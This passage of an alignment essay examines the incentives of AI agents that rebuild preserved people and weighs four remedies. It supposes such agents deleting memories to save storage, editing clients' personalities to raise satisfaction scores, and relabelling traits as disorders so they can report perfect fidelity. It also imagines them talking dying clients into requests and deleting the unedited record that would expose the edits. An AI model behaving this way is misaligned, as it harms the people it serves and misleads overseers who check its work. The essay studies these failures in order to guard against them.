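An agent that wants to save storage will remove whatever takes up the most space in the person it rebuilds. It has no reason to change her mood or loyalties. Suppose 90 of her 100 traits need one unit of storage each, and the other ten, which are detailed visual memories of people and places, need 91 units each, for a total of 1,000 units. By dropping those ten memories, the agent saves 91 percent of the space and still meets its requirement to keep 90 percent of her traits. She would know who her sister was but would be unable to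 picture her sister's face.

The pleasure-maximizing AI that Bostrom describes also simulates minds coarsely, looks up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, and lets several minds share most of their machinery. These methods would save space too. Sharing a standard breathing circuit among clients would be harmless, but an agent that gained from every saving would go on to make them share memories of childhood kitchens and first kisses, until it reached the limit.

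### AIs that keep people for their own reasons

So far a company has set the goal, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an AI with goals of its own in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mostly expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that it also has a slight preference for keeping humans. They think that even then it "probably would have some edits it wants to make to those humans."

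Yudkowsky and Soares reason that a preference for preserving something is rarely the only preference involved. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give anaesthetics to animals that insect larvae eat alive. An AI with millions of preferences would probably have some about what humans should be like. They imagine it keeping a version of humanity it found more palatable, or letting people grow and change while steering the changes towards its own strange tastes. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

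The comparison with nature is a persuasive explanation of why an AI would edit people. As the example with 20 traits shows, it would not need to dislike them. But the comparison doesn't establish how large the edits would be. The AI might change almost nothing if it cared a great deal about keeping people as they were, or it could change nearly everything if it only wanted something roughly human.

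An AI might also keep people as records. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve brains or store a digital file of how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run emulations in a controlled setting, or sell a copy of the record to distant aliens, who could run the people for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider any of these outcomes a happy ending.

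*Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* (Harms, 2026), an essay that Nectome hired Max Harms to write, is a little more hopeful about the same possibilities. Harms, too, doubts that things would go this way, but points out that preserved people take few resources to look after and contain information that exists nowhere else. Someone extremely rich would hardly burn their great-grandmother's notes for fuel, and an AI might likewise keep preserved people in case it became interested in its own history or aliens wanted to buy them. If the aliens were kind, the people who woke up could have good lives.

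A historian or a trader would have a reason to keep the record accurate, since a forged record is worth less than a real one. To that extent, an archive might be safer than a company trying to raise its satisfaction scores. But an AI could keep a perfect record of the translator and still edit every copy of her that it ran.

### Four remedies

Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals for an AI that can influence the people it serves, and found that each one either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical. Attempts to stop a rebuilder from making edits have similar problems.

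One remedy is to give the agent no credit for gains that come from edits. If a faithful rebuild would score 70 for satisfaction and an edited one would score 80, the agent gets 70 either way. This removes its reason to edit for satisfaction but gives it no reason to avoid edits, so it will still build an edited brain if that is slightly quicker. Somebody also has to estimate the 70 without waking the unedited woman, and if the agent makes the estimate, it gains by guessing high.

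Under this rule, an agent also gets no credit for good edits, such as lifting a depression that would have left her suicidal. Carroll and colleagues find the same weakness in a related rule, which evaluates outcomes by the preferences someone would have had without the AI. An AI following that rule wouldn't aim to help people become better than they would have been anyway. The rule doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Derek would have wanted to be a poet even without the AI, so the rule rewards the AI for pushing him into it.

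The company could instead have the agent match her as closely as possible and consider V only when two results were equally faithful. In the 100-trait example, the agent would then change nothing. But if ice had destroyed three traits beyond recovery, V could still determine what filled those gaps, so the rule would need to require that gaps be left empty or filled with the most probable traits.

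A milder version penalizes the agent for each change. If the penalty is 1.5 units of V and each change adds only one unit, the agent makes no changes. But if one change adds five, the agent makes it, and the changes that add most to V may be the ones the translator would most object to. Putting fidelity first is safer because no gain in V can outweigh a loss of fidelity.

The main practical drawback of putting fidelity first is delay. A better scanner may always be on the way, so the agent might never wake her. Carroll and colleagues report a similar problem with a rule that forbids the AI to influence people's preferences at all. In most of their examples, the AI can follow the rule only by doing nothing. The company could avoid an indefinite delay by setting a date and asking for the most faithful rebuild possible by then.

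A more serious objection is that strict fidelity would restore disease and trauma. Someone killed by a tumour would wake with the tumour, an addict would wake with the craving, and someone who died in terror would wake terrified. Kanwal and Tran accept a version of this objection to their own proposal. They say a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but fails when people's preferences already reflect harms such as addiction or violence.

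This is a good reason to reject an absolute rule, but it supports only the short list of exceptions in the default instruction, under which the agent repairs what would kill the client or leave them unable to decide, and asks about the rest. Asking has a real drawback for someone with nightmares about an assault, because she will keep having them until she chooses a treatment.

The list of permitted changes has to be short because an optimizing agent would use any exception it could. If the company let it repair "disorders", it could classify the translator's temper, grief and religion as symptoms. An agent that relabelled 15 traits this way could change all of them and still report perfect fidelity. Someone other than the agent should therefore write the list before the agent sees the record.

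A third remedy allows edits only if the client asked for them before she died. This protects her from changes nobody discussed with her, but the agent still has to interpret her request, and it could answer a request to be less lonely by making her stop minding her sister's absence. If the agent also interviews clients and helps them write their requests, it can talk them into asking for the edits it already wants to make.

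*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes a milder form of this influence. It counts a user's values as distorted when, for example, the AI gives a confident moral judgment and the user adopts it without thinking critically. A dying client would find it hard to resist a patient and articulate interviewer.

A client's earlier requests can also conflict with what they want later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later orders it to get her fast food. Similarly, the translator might have asked for a calmer temper and then, once awake, want the old one back. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and might ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing their causes. By that test, her complaint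 deserves more weight than a request for more edits of the same kind, because the first edit may have caused that request.

The last remedy is to keep the unedited record so that someone can undo the edits. Unlike the other remedies, this preserves the information needed to rebuild the translator even if the edits were so large that she didn't survive them, so she would not yet be dead in Merkle's sense. The record is also a fixed original for every later rebuild to match, and an outsider can use it to check what the agent changed.

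But somebody has to ask for the edits to be undone, and a woman the agent has made content probably won't. Undoing them also gets harder with time. Suppose the rebuilt woman has lived with the calm temper for ten years and has married a man who couldn't have lived with her old one. Restoring her from the record would take away the marriage and everything else since she woke. Putting back only the temper would keep her memories of the marriage but might end it. The company could instead wake the original from the record as a second person and leave the edited woman as she is, but then both women would have a claim on the same sister and the same unfinished book.

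An agent that can make edits may also be able to delete the record that shows them. One that minimizes storage would delete the record because it takes up space, and one that maximizes satisfaction might delete it because reading it could make a client unhappy. The company should keep the record somewhere the agent can't reach and tell the client's family where it is.
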